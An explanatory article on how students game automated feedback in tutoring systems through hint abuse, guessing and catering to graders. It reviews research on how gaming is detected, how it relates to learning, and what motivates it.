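# Automated feedback in tutoring systems and the risk that students learn to satisfy the grader

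## What does an automated grader check, and how can a student pass without understanding?

Automated feedback is software's response to a student's work, usually given within seconds, while the student can still act on it. An algebra tutor colours a line of working green or red. A programming course runs each submission against a set of tests, and an essay tool returns a score with a suggestion for revision. Teachers use these responses mainly as formative feedback, which helps students improve while they are learning, rather than as a final grade. The software that judges the answer is an automated grader, whether it matches steps, runs tests, fits a statistical model or prompts a language model.

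Tutoring software dates from the late 1960s, and students soon found ways around it. *Gaming the System*, Baker's retrospective on research into the problem, traces the first report to 1973, when Tait, Hartley and Anderson described it in computer lessons delivered by teletype. The problem has not changed much since. A grader can inspect only what the student submits, and a student can sometimes submit an acceptable answer without having the knowledge the exercise is supposed to teach.

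### The feedback loop

*The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (VanLehn, 2006) describes most tutoring software as two nested loops. The outer loop chooses a task, such as an equation to solve. The inner loop runs once for each step of the task. The student enters a step, the software classifies it and displays a message, and the student either repairs the step or goes on to the next. Some systems also offer a hint before the attempt. Much web-based homework has no inner loop, so it responds only to the final answer and then allows another try or moves on. *Regulative Loops, Step Loops and Task Loops* (VanLehn, 2016), a commentary, treats both loops as cases of one pattern, in which the software repeatedly compares a performance with a standard and gives advice on closing the gap.

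Tutoring systems give feedback at different times. Andes, a physics tutor, colours each equation as soon as the student types it. SQL-Tutor, which teaches the database language SQL, shows no feedback until the student presses a submit button. The first press shows only whether the whole solution is correct, and a second press highlights a wrong step. Sherlock, a trainer for people who repair aircraft electronics, gives nearly all its feedback after the task is over.

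In many tutors, the result of the check also updates a student model, the software's running record of what the student has mastered. Under mastery learning, a common design, that record determines whether the student gets more practice on a unit or moves to the next one. A student who passes without understanding therefore misses a correction and may also lose the practice that would have exposed the gap.

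VanLehn also distinguishes a step from a learning event. A learning event is the moment when a student builds or applies a piece of knowledge. It happens in the mind, where software cannot observe it, while a step happens on the screen. For example, a student solving 2.3x = 42.45 might type x = 18.46 after dividing both sides by 2.3 and rounding to two decimal places, or after copying the number from a neighbour's screen. The software receives the same characters either way, so anything it records about the student's knowledge is an inference.

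### What each kind of grader checks

- A step-by-step tutor compares each line of work with the steps it can recognise as correct. Its designers also have to settle what happens to a step that the software cannot classify: the Algebra Cognitive Tutor, a widely used school program, marks it wrong, while SQL-Tutor marks it right. The Cognitive Tutor's policy invites false negatives (right answers marked wrong), and SQL-Tutor's invites false positives (wrong answers marked right).
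- A programming test suite runs the student's code on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. It checks the program's behaviour on those inputs only. Code that merely lists the expected outputs can pass, and so can code that fails on a case nobody thought to test.
- A short-answer grader looks in a sentence or two of the student's own words for the ideas that a good answer should contain. AutoTutor, for instance, asks about the motion of some falling keys and uses statistical language processing to find two ideas in the reply: that the keys are in free fall, and that gravity is the only force on them. It has only the student's wording to go on, and wording can match an idea that the student does not hold.
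- An essay scorer typically predicts the mark a human rater would give, using features that software can measure. Wang, Matsumura and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions to Research on Automated Writing Scoring and Feedback Systems*, note that overall scores often rest on spelling, grammar, syntax and length, because software measures these most reliably. Their own system, eRevise, scores how well 10- to 13-year-olds use evidence from a text, and it does so from the number of pieces of evidence, their specificity, a measure of whether the student explained or merely listed them, and the word count.
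- A language model that serves as a grader receives the question, the answer and usually a marking guide, and generates a judgement. It can deal with answers that no designer foresaw, since it needs no fixed list of steps or features. It still works from the submitted text alone, and a fluent or confident phrasing can affect the result.

Each of these checks is a proxy for understanding, measuring something that usually goes along with it. *Measuring Up* (Koretz, 2008) uses an example to explain how school tests can fail as proxies. An employer who wants interns with large vocabularies tests applicants on 40 well-chosen words. This works reasonably well because people who know more of the 40 tend to know more words in general. But if someone teaches every applicant those 40 words just before the test, scores go up and the employer can no longer infer from them who has the larger vocabulary,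 even though the words were a good sample and the applicants really do know them.

Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, gives a more exact account. A score depends on many "performance elements", which include knowledge of the subject but also such things as familiarity with a question format. Each element has a test weight, meaning how strongly the score responds to it, and an inference weight, meaning how much it matters to what the teacher wants to know. If pᵢ is the student's performance on element i, tᵢ its test weight and wᵢ its inference weight, a simplified version of the idea is:

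score = Σ tᵢpᵢ  and  understanding = Σ wᵢpᵢ

The two sums can rise together as long as students improve on every element. But a student who works only on elements with a large t and a small w raises the score far more than the understanding. In essay scoring, length is one such element. When Wang and colleagues removed word count from eRevise's scoring, the scores became less accurate, so length had been useful for prediction. But teachers don't set essays to test whether pupils can write more words. The opposite case is an element with a large w and a t of zero, such as explaining why a method works when the software requires only the result.

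Wang and colleagues point out that a program can agree closely with human raters without measuring the skill it is supposed to measure. They therefore also checked whether eRevise's scores correlated with other signs of the skill, and found a moderate correlation with results on the state reading test. This is better evidence than agreement with raters, but the correlation may not last. In 1951 the test developer E. F. Lindquist, whom Koretz quotes, warned that prolonged use of a test tends to weaken its correlation with the wider skill, because the behaviour that earns marks becomes the real aim of teaching.

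### Gaming the system, and what only looks like it

Exploiting a grader is usually called gaming the system. *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) brought the term into use, after observations of 12- to 14-year-olds working with a mathematics tutor. The paper defined it as trying to get correct answers and advance through the curriculum by exploiting regularities in the software's feedback and help. Its examples were hint abuse, in which a student clicks quickly through the hints until one gives the answer, and systematic guessing, such as entering 1, 2, 3, 4 until the software accepts a number. Baker later broadened the definition to any attempt to succeed at an educational task by exploiting properties of the system instead of thinking through the material. The broader definition suits essay scorers and programming tests, which may have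 no hints to abuse.

Both definitions require an attempt to exploit something, and that helps to separate three behaviours that can all end with a green tick.

Extracting the answer means getting it from the software's hints or from its feedback on repeated guesses. The grader correctly marks the student's final answer as right, but this doesn't show that the student could have produced it alone.

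Catering to the grader means shaping an answer to what one believes will earn marks, whether or not one understands the subject. A close parallel in school testing is what Koretz calls coaching, or preparation aimed at incidental features of a test. Over four years, New York's seventh-grade mathematics tests included five questions on comparing numbers in scientific notation, and four of them required pupils to pick the largest of four numbers. A pupil can answer these without knowing what an exponent is, by choosing the number with the biggest exponent and, if two are tied, the one with the bigger number in front. An able student may also cater, for example by adding a keyword to an explanation that was already complete, so catering alone does not prove ignorance. Catering amounts to gaming when it replaces thinking about the material.

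A student can also benefit from a grading error without knowing it. SQL-Tutor's policy on unclassifiable steps allows this. If a student writes a faulty query in good faith and the software fails to identify the fault, it marks the query "correct". The student is not gaming the system, but the error may still do harm, because a student who is told the query is correct has no reason to re-examine the misconception behind it.

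Limiting hints can reduce extraction but not false positives, which call for a more accurate grader. Greater accuracy wouldn't prevent extraction, because in those cases the marking was already accurate.

Baker and colleagues distinguish gaming, which exploits a loophole, from cheating, which breaks a rule. They compare gaming to preparation for the SAT, the American college entrance test. Companies openly teach students to use the structure of the questions to guess better, and few people call this cheating. Handing in a classmate's program as one's own is cheating, even if the program is excellent and the grader marks it correctly. But what counts as cheating depends on the rules of the classroom. VanLehn describes an ethnographic study of classes using a geometry tutor, in which pupils constantly asked their neighbours for help. The teachers liked this because it freed them to spend time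 with the pupils who most needed a discussion.

Legitimate use of feedback is harder to distinguish from gaming, because the clicks can be identical. A student who asks for a hint, reads it and then works out the step is using the tutor as its designers hoped, and so is one who sees a line turn red and looks for the mistake. For this reason, observers in Baker and colleagues' study recorded gaming only when they saw several rapid, systematic errors or help requests within a 20-second observation. Some adaptation to the format is also harmless or even useful. Koretz gives the example of young children who have never filled in a machine-readable answer sheet. A few minutes of practice makes their scores more trustworthy, because the unfamiliar sheet would otherwise hide what they know. Learning to type the units after a number because the tutor rejects answers without them seems similar.

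The same problem can arise with human tutors. VanLehn recalls suspecting, as a volunteer tutor in college, that some students pretended not to understand so that he would give them the solution.

### Performance during practice and learning

Even if every student were sincere and the grader never erred, its scores could still mislead, because performance during practice can differ from learning. Psychologists knew this long before tutoring software existed, and Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) review the evidence in *Learning Versus Performance*. They define performance as what an observer can measure during practice or just after it, which fluctuates. They define learning as relatively permanent changes in behaviour or knowledge that support long-term retention and transfer, meaning success on problems that differ from those practised.

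Performance during practice can understate or overstate learning. In a 1969 experiment by Stelmach, people practised climbing a ladder. One group practised more than it rested, and the other rested more than it practised. The rested group climbed more rungs during training, but the tired group had caught up by a later test. Fatigue had lowered the tired group's training scores and hidden much of what its members had learned. The reverse happens when people practise the same thing repeatedly in one sitting, which usually improves their immediate results, although spreading the practice out usually produces better long-term retention. Soderstrom and Bjork say that the conditions that produce the most errors in practice are often those that produce the most learning. Their evidence comes largely from motor skills and verbal learning, so it does not show how large the effect is in an algebra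 tutor, but it is enough to make a long run of correct answers weak evidence of learning.

Tutoring software adds another reason for doubt because it helps the student produce the answers. A hint may name the next operation, and a red line marks where an error is. To find out what the student can do alone, a researcher has to give an unaided test, which removes the tutor, its hints and its feedback. A delayed test is given days or weeks later, so that the student cannot rely on what is still fresh. A transfer test changes the problems, so that remembering the form of the practised ones is not enough. In an interview with Education Week (2008), Koretz described this last requirement with a phrase from Audrey Qualls, saying that students with real gains can cope with "unfamiliar particulars".

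A study may meet only one of these conditions. Baker and colleagues had students draw a scatterplot before and after the tutor lesson. The two exercises had nearly the same structure, and half of the students got each one first. This design measures how well students could use the skills the tutor had just taught on their own, but not how much they retained a month later. A result based only on scores inside the system is weaker evidence than a result that meets any of these conditions, because extraction and catering raise those scores directly.

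An unaided test is still a proxy, because it samples a subject just as the 40 words sampled a vocabulary. Its advantage is that the students have not spent weeks adjusting their work to it.

### Score inflation and the second test

Researchers who study school testing use this advantage to detect score inflation, which Koretz defines as a rise in scores without a matching rise in proficiency in the subject. They compare gains on the test that teachers have been preparing pupils for with gains on a second test of the same subject, often called an audit test. If pupils have become better at mathematics, and not just at one mathematics test, most of the gain should appear on both.

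Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, made the first such comparison in a large, poor, urban American school district. The district used one commercial test, "Test C", until 1986 and then switched to another, "Test B". Scores were in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the national midpoint for the spring of third grade and each 0.1 is about a month of schooling. The median school's mathematics score fell from 4.25 to 3.7 with the switch, then rose to about 4.3 by 1990. The researchers then gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The median school scored 3.83, roughly four months below the district's 1986 result on the same test. After the researchers adjusted for the different ages of the two tests' norms, the 1990 gap between Test B and Test C was about six months.

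To check whether children had not tried because the test counted for nothing, the researchers gave another group a second version of Test B, which also counted for nothing. Those scores were within a month of the official ones. The reading results were less clear. Pupils' scores on the old test had fallen since 1986, but in 1990 the median school did about as well on Test C as on Test B.

The 1991 study did not identify its district or tests, as a critic of this research fairly complains in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, which also calls the evidence "less than abundant." Other studies now name the states and use public data. They compare state test results with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that a sample of pupils takes and that has little consequence for their schools. Kentucky is a useful case because its legislature required the state test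 to follow NAEP's frameworks. Koretz reports that fourth-grade reading scores there rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation (the usual unit for the spread of scores) in two years on the state test, but did not rise at all on NAEP. In Texas, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, found that fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test between 1994 and 1998, compared with 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP.

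The typical gap is much smaller than in these dramatic cases. The newest estimate, from *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), is that state scores rose faster than NAEP scores by an average of about 0.05 standard deviations every two years from 2009 to 2024. The two sets of trends correlated at between 0.74 and 0.83, so a state whose own scores improve has usually made some progress on NAEP too. Gaps can come from differences in what the tests cover as well as from test preparation, and Koretz accepts that most studies cannot separate the causes. A large gap between tests with the same purpose is good reason to suspect inflation, but a small gap is hard to interpret.

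The method needs some care when applied to tutoring software. In the school studies, mostly teachers adapted, and they adapted to a test given once a year. With an automated grader, the students themselves adapt, and they may get a verdict on every attempt, dozens of times an hour. This gives them far more chances to learn what the grader accepts, but also to learn the subject, so only a second test can show which has happened.

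In an invented example, two classes use the same tutor for a term, but with different rules about hints and resubmission. Both classes start with an average of 50 points on the tutor's grader and 50 on an unaided test.

| Invented data | Gain on the automated grader | Gain on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | 20 points | 5 points |
| Class B | 12 points | 9 points |

Class A leads by 8 points in the grader's scores, but class B leads by 4 on the unaided test. If a school looked only at the tutor's dashboard, it would adopt class A's rules for everyone, and its students would learn less.

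A point probably does not mean the same on both measures, so we cannot conclude that 25% of class A's gain was real (5 out of 20) and 75% of class B's (9 out of 12). If the unaided test is simply harder, both percentages are too low. The reversal of the ranking holds regardless, because each ranking compares the two classes on a single measure. We also cannot tell from these figures what happened in class A. Its students may have clicked through hints, discovered which phrases earn marks, or worked honestly in long sessions and forgotten most of the material. And with only 25 students in each class, a difference of 4 points on the unaided test could easily be chance.

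## Do students who abuse hints or guess their way through a tutor learn less?

Students who abuse hints or guess their way through a step-by-step tutor learn less on average. They tend to score lower on tests they take without the tutor, and a gap seems to remain even when researchers compare them with classmates who started out knowing equally little. It is less certain how much of the gap this behavior causes, because the students who do it most were usually struggling already, and some students who appear in the logs to be abusing hints may be studying them.

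Most of the evidence comes from Cognitive Tutors, a family of mathematics programs that includes the Algebra Cognitive Tutor. Carnegie Learning, the company behind them, now sells the software to American schools as MATHia.

### How a student gets through a step

A Cognitive Tutor breaks each problem into steps and ties each step to a narrow skill, such as dividing both sides of an equation by the same number. It marks each entry immediately and, for some common mistakes, shows a message specific to the mistake. The student has to get every step right to finish the problem, but can ask for hints when stuck. The first hint usually restates the goal of the step, later ones explain how to reach it, and the last, called the bottom-out hint, gives the answer. Students therefore don't stay stuck for long, but the fastest way to complete a step may not require any algebra.

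Suppose that two students have reached 3x = 18 and must now enter the value of x. The log might look like this:

| Time (invented example) | Student who abuses hints | Student who guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Opens hint 1: get x on its own | Enters 3, wrong |
| 2 seconds | Opens hint 2: undo the multiplication by 3 | Enters 4, wrong |
| 3 seconds | Opens hint 3: divide 18 by 3 and enter 6 | Enters 5, wrong |
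| 5 seconds | Enters 6, right | Enters 6, right |

The first student abused the hints and the second guessed systematically, so neither had to know that division undoes multiplication. Hint abuse can be common. According to LearnLab's *Help abuse*, a short reference entry, Aleven and colleagues found that it made up 36% of students' actions in one unit of a geometry tutor, or 14% if each burst of rapid hint requests counts as a single action.

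### How a lucky guess raises the mastery estimate

In a Cognitive Tutor, the student model holds an estimate, for each skill, of the probability that the student has mastered it. The usual way to update the estimate is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson published in 1995. It assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't, and it allows for two kinds of misleading answer. A student who knows the skill sometimes slips and answers wrong, and a student who doesn't know it sometimes guesses right. If P is the estimate before the answer, s the slip rate and g the guess rate, then the estimate after a right answer is

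P(1 − s) / [P(1 − s) + (1 − P)g]

If the starting estimate that a student knows a skill is 0.30, then 30 out of 100 such students know it. With a slip rate of 0.10, 27 of those 30 answer right. With a guess rate of 0.20, 14 of the other 70 also answer right. So 27 of the 41 right answers come from students who know the skill, and a right answer raises the estimate to about 0.66.

Now suppose the step is a menu with two plausible options, so guesses succeed half the time. Then 35 of the 70 students without the skill get it right, and the estimate should be 27/62, or about 0.44. The tutor will still compute 0.66 if its designers set the guess rate at 0.20.

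The error grows with repetition. MATHia counts a skill as mastered when the estimate reaches 0.95. With the assumed guess rate, three right answers in a row take the estimate from 0.30 to about 0.98, and the student moves on. With the true guess rate, the same three answers justify an estimate of only about 0.71, and it would take seven in a row to pass 0.95. (The full method also adds a little after every step for learning from practice, which these figures leave out.)

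Tutors limit the damage by scoring only the first attempt at each step. The guesser in the table gets no credit for the 6 because the first entry was a 3, and that wrong answer lowers the estimate from 0.30 to about 0.05. Hints can also count against the student. Levin, Baker and colleagues report in *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time* that in 2005 the Cognitive Tutor scored any hint request before the first attempt as an error. This penalized students who used hints well, because reading one hint counted as much against them as a wrong answer. By 2021, only the bottom-out hint counted as an error. A right answer after the first hint earned full credit, and a right answer after a middle hint did not change the estimate.

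Under either rule, a student who relies on bottom-out hints should keep getting more practice on the same skill. But Baker and colleagues noted in 2004 that this safeguard doesn't always work, because the tutor eventually runs out of new problems and reassigns old ones, and teachers sometimes move slow students on to the next lesson so that they don't fall too far behind the class.

Recent work suggests that guessing is the bigger threat to the estimates. In *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) added simulated gaming to the records of 59 Cognitive Tutor students and 1,709 students who had used ASSISTments, a web-based mathematics tutor. They fitted three kinds of student model to the altered records, including Bayesian knowledge tracing. The models' predictions tended to get worse, most of all when the simulated students guessed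 at random. Because the gaming was simulated, the study shows that gaming can make the predictions worse, but not how much it does so among real students.

### The 2004 classroom study

According to Baker's retrospective, Aleven and Koedinger had linked hint abuse to poorer learning by 2000. In 2004, Baker and colleagues compared gaming the tutor with more ordinary ways of wasting a lesson. They followed 70 students in five classes at two suburban schools through a two-period lesson on scatterplots.

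Two observers watched the students in each class in a fixed order, so that dramatic incidents would not draw their attention. In each 20-second observation, they watched one student out of the corner of their eye and noted the first behaviour they saw: working, talking about the work, chatting, doing something else alone, doing nothing, or gaming the tutor. This gave 563 observations, about eight per student.

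Gaming was rare, making up 3% of the observations, and observers saw it in only 17 of the 70 students. How often a student gamed correlated at −0.38 with the post-test, which students took without the tutor's help. That is about as strong as the post-test's correlation with the pre-test (0.32) or a general end-of-course test (0.36). Chatting took up 11% of the time, but its correlation with the post-test was only −0.19 and not statistically significant, and the correlation for doing nothing was −0.08. If gaming did harm only by using up lesson time, chatting should have done more harm. The correlation for gaming was still −0.34 after the researchers controlled for the pre-test and the end-of-course test.

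They also compared groups of students directly:

| Group | Students | Pre-test | Post-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed often (over 10% of observations) | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never seen gaming, pre-test 17% or lower | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| All who were never seen gaming | 53 | 49% | 78% |

The first two rows make the fairest comparison because those students began with nearly the same scores. The frequent gamers gained 36 points and the others gained 61. The difference is large but rests on eight students and is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.10). The measure of gaming was also rough, since a single sighting was enough to put a student observed eight times above 10%. Random error of this kind usually weakens a correlation, so the real link may be stronger than −0.38, but it also makes any statement about the eight individuals unreliable.

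Cocea, Hershkovitz and Baker (2009), in *The impact of off-task and gaming behaviors on learning*, tested whether students learned less from the step in question (immediate harm) or completed fewer steps and so got less practice overall (aggregate harm). Gaming tended to do immediate harm, and off-task behaviour tended to do aggregate harm. This fits the classroom results. A student who chats for a minute comes back to the same unsolved step, whereas a student who games the step gets past it without working it out. Liu and colleagues cite a similar finding by Gong and colleagues that students who gamed showed little or no improvement with practice, though this was measured inside the tutor.

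Other studies have followed students for longer. Pardos and colleagues (2014) linked gaming during the school year to lower scores on state tests, and San Pedro and colleagues (2013) used middle-school students' tutor logs to predict who would later enrol in college, with gaming among the warning signs. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, cite further studies in which students who gamed more got lower grades and were less likely to choose a science or engineering major. A tutor's hints can't inflate these outcomes, so they are a useful check that the link between gaming and poor results isn't limited to one post-test. But they are poor evidence about causes, because a 13-year-old who games a mathematics tutor probably differs from classmates in many other ways that affect college, and the gaming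 itself probably has little effect.

### How researchers detect gaming in logs

Observers can't sit in a classroom all year, so the longer studies need software that finds gaming in the tutor's logs. To develop it, human coders first read short runs of logged actions, called "clips", which look much like the table of hints and guesses above, and label each one as gaming or not. Researchers use kappa to measure agreement between coders, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The coders in the study by Levin and colleagues reached 0.62. They labelled about 5% of clips from 2021 as gaming, almost the same share as in data from 2005.

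One way to automate the coding is to write down the coder's rules. For *Cross-System Transfer of Machine Learned and Knowledge Engineered Models* (2015), Paquette, Baker and colleagues interviewed an expert coder, watched her work and coded clips alongside her, and ended up with 13 patterns. In one of them, a student enters a wrong answer, quickly tries the same answer in a different part of the problem, and is wrong again. The alternative is to train a classifier, where researchers supply features of each clip, such as the time per action and the number of past errors on the step, and a machine-learning program finds the combination that best predicts the human labels.

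Classifiers work well on data similar to their training data but often badly on other data. A common measure of a detector's accuracy is the chance that, given one gaming case and one non-gaming case, it picks out the gaming case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues trained a detector on students from 2003. It scored 0.85 on students from that year and 0.76 on students from the next, a modest loss given that students teach each other new ways to game. Accuracy fell much more on a new lesson. A detector that scored 0.92 on the scatterplot lesson scored 0.55 on a geometry lesson, even though the observers had noticed no substantial difference in how students gamed the two.

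The expert's rules seem to transfer better to other tutors. Paquette and colleagues' 13 patterns agreed with human coders at a kappa of 0.33 on new clips from the algebra tutor they came from, and at 0.46 to 0.48 on the scatterplot tutor. Agreement fell to between 0.23 and 0.26 in ASSISTments, where a student who immediately gets the final answer right never sees the intermediate steps.

Detectors also age. Levin and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on the 2005 logs and tested them on the 2021 logs:

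| Type of classifier | 2005 data only | 2021 data only | Trained on 2005, tested on 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Neural network | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| XGBoost | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.33 |

The old-fashioned decision tree held up, but the more flexible methods did much worse than before. XGBoost scored 0.33, which is worse than random guessing. It had relied heavily on whether the tutor recognised an error as a common mistake, and the designers had changed the list of recognised mistakes in the meantime. Levin and colleagues think this change is a likely cause but did not isolate its effect. Their 2021 sample contained only 31 gaming clips, so the exact figures are uncertain, though the largest drops are too big to be due to chance.

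Newer work tries to make detectors easier to inspect or build. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) presents a neural network whose learned patterns a person can read, which would make it easier to spot a detector that depends on something a redesign will change. Liu and colleagues suggest borrowing anomaly detection methods from computer security that need no human labels. That would save a lot of work, but these methods will also flag students who are unusual for innocent reasons.

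### When detected gaming is harmless

A detector can agree with human coders without finding behaviour that hurts learning. In *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection*, Huang, Dang and colleagues ran the 13 patterns on the logs of 129 students who had used a different algebra tutor. The patterns flagged 18% of actions, far more than in earlier studies, and a student's rate of flagged actions had almost no correlation with their learning gain (−0.02). In one of the two versions of the tutor, students with more flagged actions tended to score higher on the post-test.

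Drop-down menus explained most of the odd result. Some steps asked students to choose a description from a menu, where trying one option after another takes little effort, and the patterns often flagged this as gaming. In the version with the odd result, the menus came in the later units. Stronger students reached those units sooner and spent more of their time on menus, so they looked like gamers.

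Huang and colleagues corrected for this with an idea from item response theory, a method for scoring tests. The theory gives a student more credit for getting hard questions right than for getting easy ones right. In the same way, their model rates a student's tendency to game as higher if the student games on steps where few others do. In outline:

log-odds that the patterns flag an action = student's tendency + step format + pre-test score + practice so far

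The effects of the pre-test and of practice can also differ by format. Based on the fitted numbers, for a student who is average in every respect, the patterns flag about 27% of actions on menu steps, 11% on text-box steps and 3% on table steps. After these differences were removed, the correlation between gaming and learning gain became −0.18.

This figure calls for some caution as evidence of harm, because Huang and colleagues built up the model by checking which terms strengthened the link with learning. The same model's correlations in two later groups, of 222 and 99 students, are more persuasive. They were −0.20 and −0.36, compared with −0.04 and −0.29 for the raw patterns.

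Much earlier, Baker and colleagues had found that some students gamed without learning poorly. Their cross-lesson study labelled these students GAMED-NOT-HURT and those who gamed and learned poorly GAMED-HURT. Their detector could distinguish the two groups in the logs with an accuracy of 0.96, so the groups seem to have behaved differently too. Its accuracy fell to 0.69 on the next year's students, who gamed 88% more often than the previous year's, although a smaller share of the gamers learned poorly. These results show that a raw count of gaming is a poor guide to who needs help, but they can't show that gaming hurt anyone, since the labels depend on how much each student learned.

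### Is gaming the cause?

A student who is lost has more reason to game the tutor, and would probably learn less anyway. In the 2004 classroom study, students with lower pre-test scores gamed more (a correlation of −0.27), and none of the eight frequent gamers had scored above 17%. Comparing them with equally low scorers who never gamed only partly accounts for this, because a pre-test on which both groups average 7 or 8% can't distinguish a student who has almost grasped the idea from one who is baffled by it. Controlling for end-of-course scores removes some of this difference, but probably not all.

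General boredom is a less convincing explanation, because apart from gaming, the frequent gamers were off task about as often (15% of the time) as the students who never gamed (14%). Baker and colleagues thought it more likely that students game on the steps they find hardest, or that they care more about finishing than about learning. If students game on the hardest steps, gaming would do more harm than its 3% share of the time suggests. If they care more about finishing, gaming might be mainly a symptom of that attitude, and stopping it might not improve learning.

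Some hint abuse may help students learn. A student who has no idea how to start can get little from an abstract hint, and research on worked examples shows that beginners often learn well by studying a full solution. *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples* (Shih, Koedinger and Scheines, 2008) argued that a student who clicks straight to the bottom-out hint may be looking for a worked example. Clicks alone don't show whether a student means to study the hint or just copy it, but the time the student then spends thinking might. A student who asks a chatbot for a full solution may likewise want to study it or just copy it.

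A log doesn't record thinking, so Shih and colleagues estimated it from the gaps between actions. They added the time a student spent on the hint before typing the answer to the time spent reflecting on it afterwards:

thinking time = (time from hint to answer − typing time) + (time to the next move − usual time for such a move)

If a student takes 9 seconds to enter an answer that needs 1 second of typing, then 7 seconds on a next move that usually takes 5, the estimate is (9 − 1) + (7 − 5) = 10 seconds. Single estimates are unreliable because the student may have been distracted, so the researchers used each student's median times.

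Among 18 students using a geometry tutor, this thinking time correlated at 0.48 with the gain from pre-test to post-test, whereas total time on the tutor correlated at only 0.23. In a second group of 19, whom the tutor also asked to name the theorem behind each answer, thinking time correlated with the gain at 0.41. Thinking time barely correlated with pre-test scores in either group, so the result doesn't simply reflect what students already knew. But both groups were very small, and a 95% confidence interval around the 0.48 runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.77. Students who pause over a hint may also be more careful in general, and the study did not test whether they would have learned more by struggling with the step first.

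The harm from repeated guessing also varies. Huang and colleagues cite Roll and colleagues (2014), who found that on steps where students knew little to begin with, those who kept trying and failing without help learned more than those who asked for it. A detector might well flag those failed attempts as systematic guessing.

To study what students think while gaming a tutor, Zhang and colleagues asked ten university students to talk aloud as they worked with a chemistry tutor, and coded 39 of 117 clips as gaming. Students said an average of 105 words in the gaming clips and 74 in the others. They read out or restated the tutor's information in 46% of the gaming clips, against 24% of the rest. One student read a hint that mentioned 32.04 grams, said "Let's see what that means" and typed in the number without its decimal point. The student seems to have been paying attention, but wasn't obviously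 learning. Zhang and colleagues interpret gaming as badly directed effort, in which students react to feedback instead of planning.

The evidence that students plan less while gaming is weak. Students voiced a plan in about 8 of the 39 gaming clips and 21 of the other 78, and numbers that small cannot support the paper's narrow confidence interval (0.54 to 0.55 for the odds ratio). The analysis also compared only what students said and did not compare how much they learned. The ten participants, whom a researcher prompted to keep talking, may also game differently from schoolchildren. Baker recalls that a colleague's laboratory participants stopped gaming when she told them to, whereas pupils in classrooms usually started again as soon as the teacher walked away.

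An experiment would give stronger evidence than these correlations, but researchers can't easily tell a random half of a class to game the tutor. They can instead randomise which students get features that can be exploited. Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues did this in a trial with two conditions, one of which offered immediate hints and feedback, to see how such support affects students who are prone to gaming. A trial like this measures the effect of the support, which a designer can change, and not the effect of gaming itself.

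## Why do students game a tutor, and which changes to the tutor reduce it?

Students game a tutor partly because they don't know the material well, and probably also because the lesson is unclear. Their attitudes to computers and mathematics seem to contribute a little, but no single motive explains much of the gaming. Designers have found several ways to reduce it, but only a few have raised scores on a test taken without the tutor.

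### Motives, moods and missing knowledge

Researchers first suspected that students game a tutor because they mainly want to do well or look clever (a performance goal) rather than understand the material (a learning goal). Earlier studies had found that students with performance goals look for the answer before trying a problem, which resembles hint abuse. Researchers also suspected anxiety, since a student who expects to fail may see gaming as the only way to finish.

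Baker, Roll and colleagues tested both ideas in *Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?* (2005), with 102 students aged about 12 to 14. The students answered a questionnaire and worked through the scatterplot lesson from the 2004 classroom study. One question asked what kind of problems they wanted from the tutor. Three of the four answers showed a performance goal, such as wanting easy problems in order to do well. The fourth was problems they would learn a lot from, even if they looked less smart. A detector estimated from the logs how often each student gamed in the way that goes with poor learning.

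The study supported neither idea, since gaming had a correlation of 0.00 with performance goals and −0.04 with anxiety about the tutor. Students with performance goals worked more slowly than the others (a median of 4.9 seconds per action, against 4.4) and made slightly fewer errors, perhaps because they cared more about getting each step right than about finishing many problems. They learned about as much as the others. Two questions are a crude measure of a student's goals, so the study could have missed a weak link, but performance goals are unlikely to be the main cause of gaming.

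Students who disliked computers tended to game more (a correlation of 0.19), as did students who disliked the tutor (0.20), though each attitude accounts for only about 4% of the variation in gaming between students. Baker and colleagues suggest that a student who dislikes computers may not believe that a computer's hints can teach anything, or may game as a way of refusing to work without the teacher noticing. Gaming or struggling could also have caused the dislike, because these students were taking a year-long course with the tutor and had already used it.

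Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Gamification on Gamers*, studied a wider range of traits among 402 seventh-graders who used ASSISTments with immediate hints and feedback. Earlier attainment was the clearest predictor. For each standard deviation higher a student scored on the state mathematics test, the odds of gaming in any 20-second clip were about 27% lower. Students with a stronger negative reaction to mathematics had about 17% higher odds of gaming. More confident students gamed slightly more, and more anxious students gamed less.

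*The Effect of Assistance on Gamers* (2024), a companion paper by the same researchers, suggests that students who know little but feel confident may turn to gaming when the tutor marks them wrong, whereas anxious students work cautiously. This is plausible, but the model included the total score from the anxiety questionnaire as well as its parts on negative reactions and lack of confidence, which makes the separate figures hard to interpret. Students who spent less time on the pre-tests also gamed more, so some gaming may just come from a habit of rushing.

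Boredom and frustration are harder to study because they come and go within a lesson. Vanacore and colleagues reviewed earlier work and concluded that gaming is associated more with frustration than with general disengagement, and that confused students start to game when the tutor's help doesn't meet their needs. In *Using educational data mining to design tutor lessons*, a plan for an experiment, Baker instead named boredom and confusion as the feelings likely linked to gaming. In both accounts, the feelings depend on the lesson as well as the student.

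### Student or lesson

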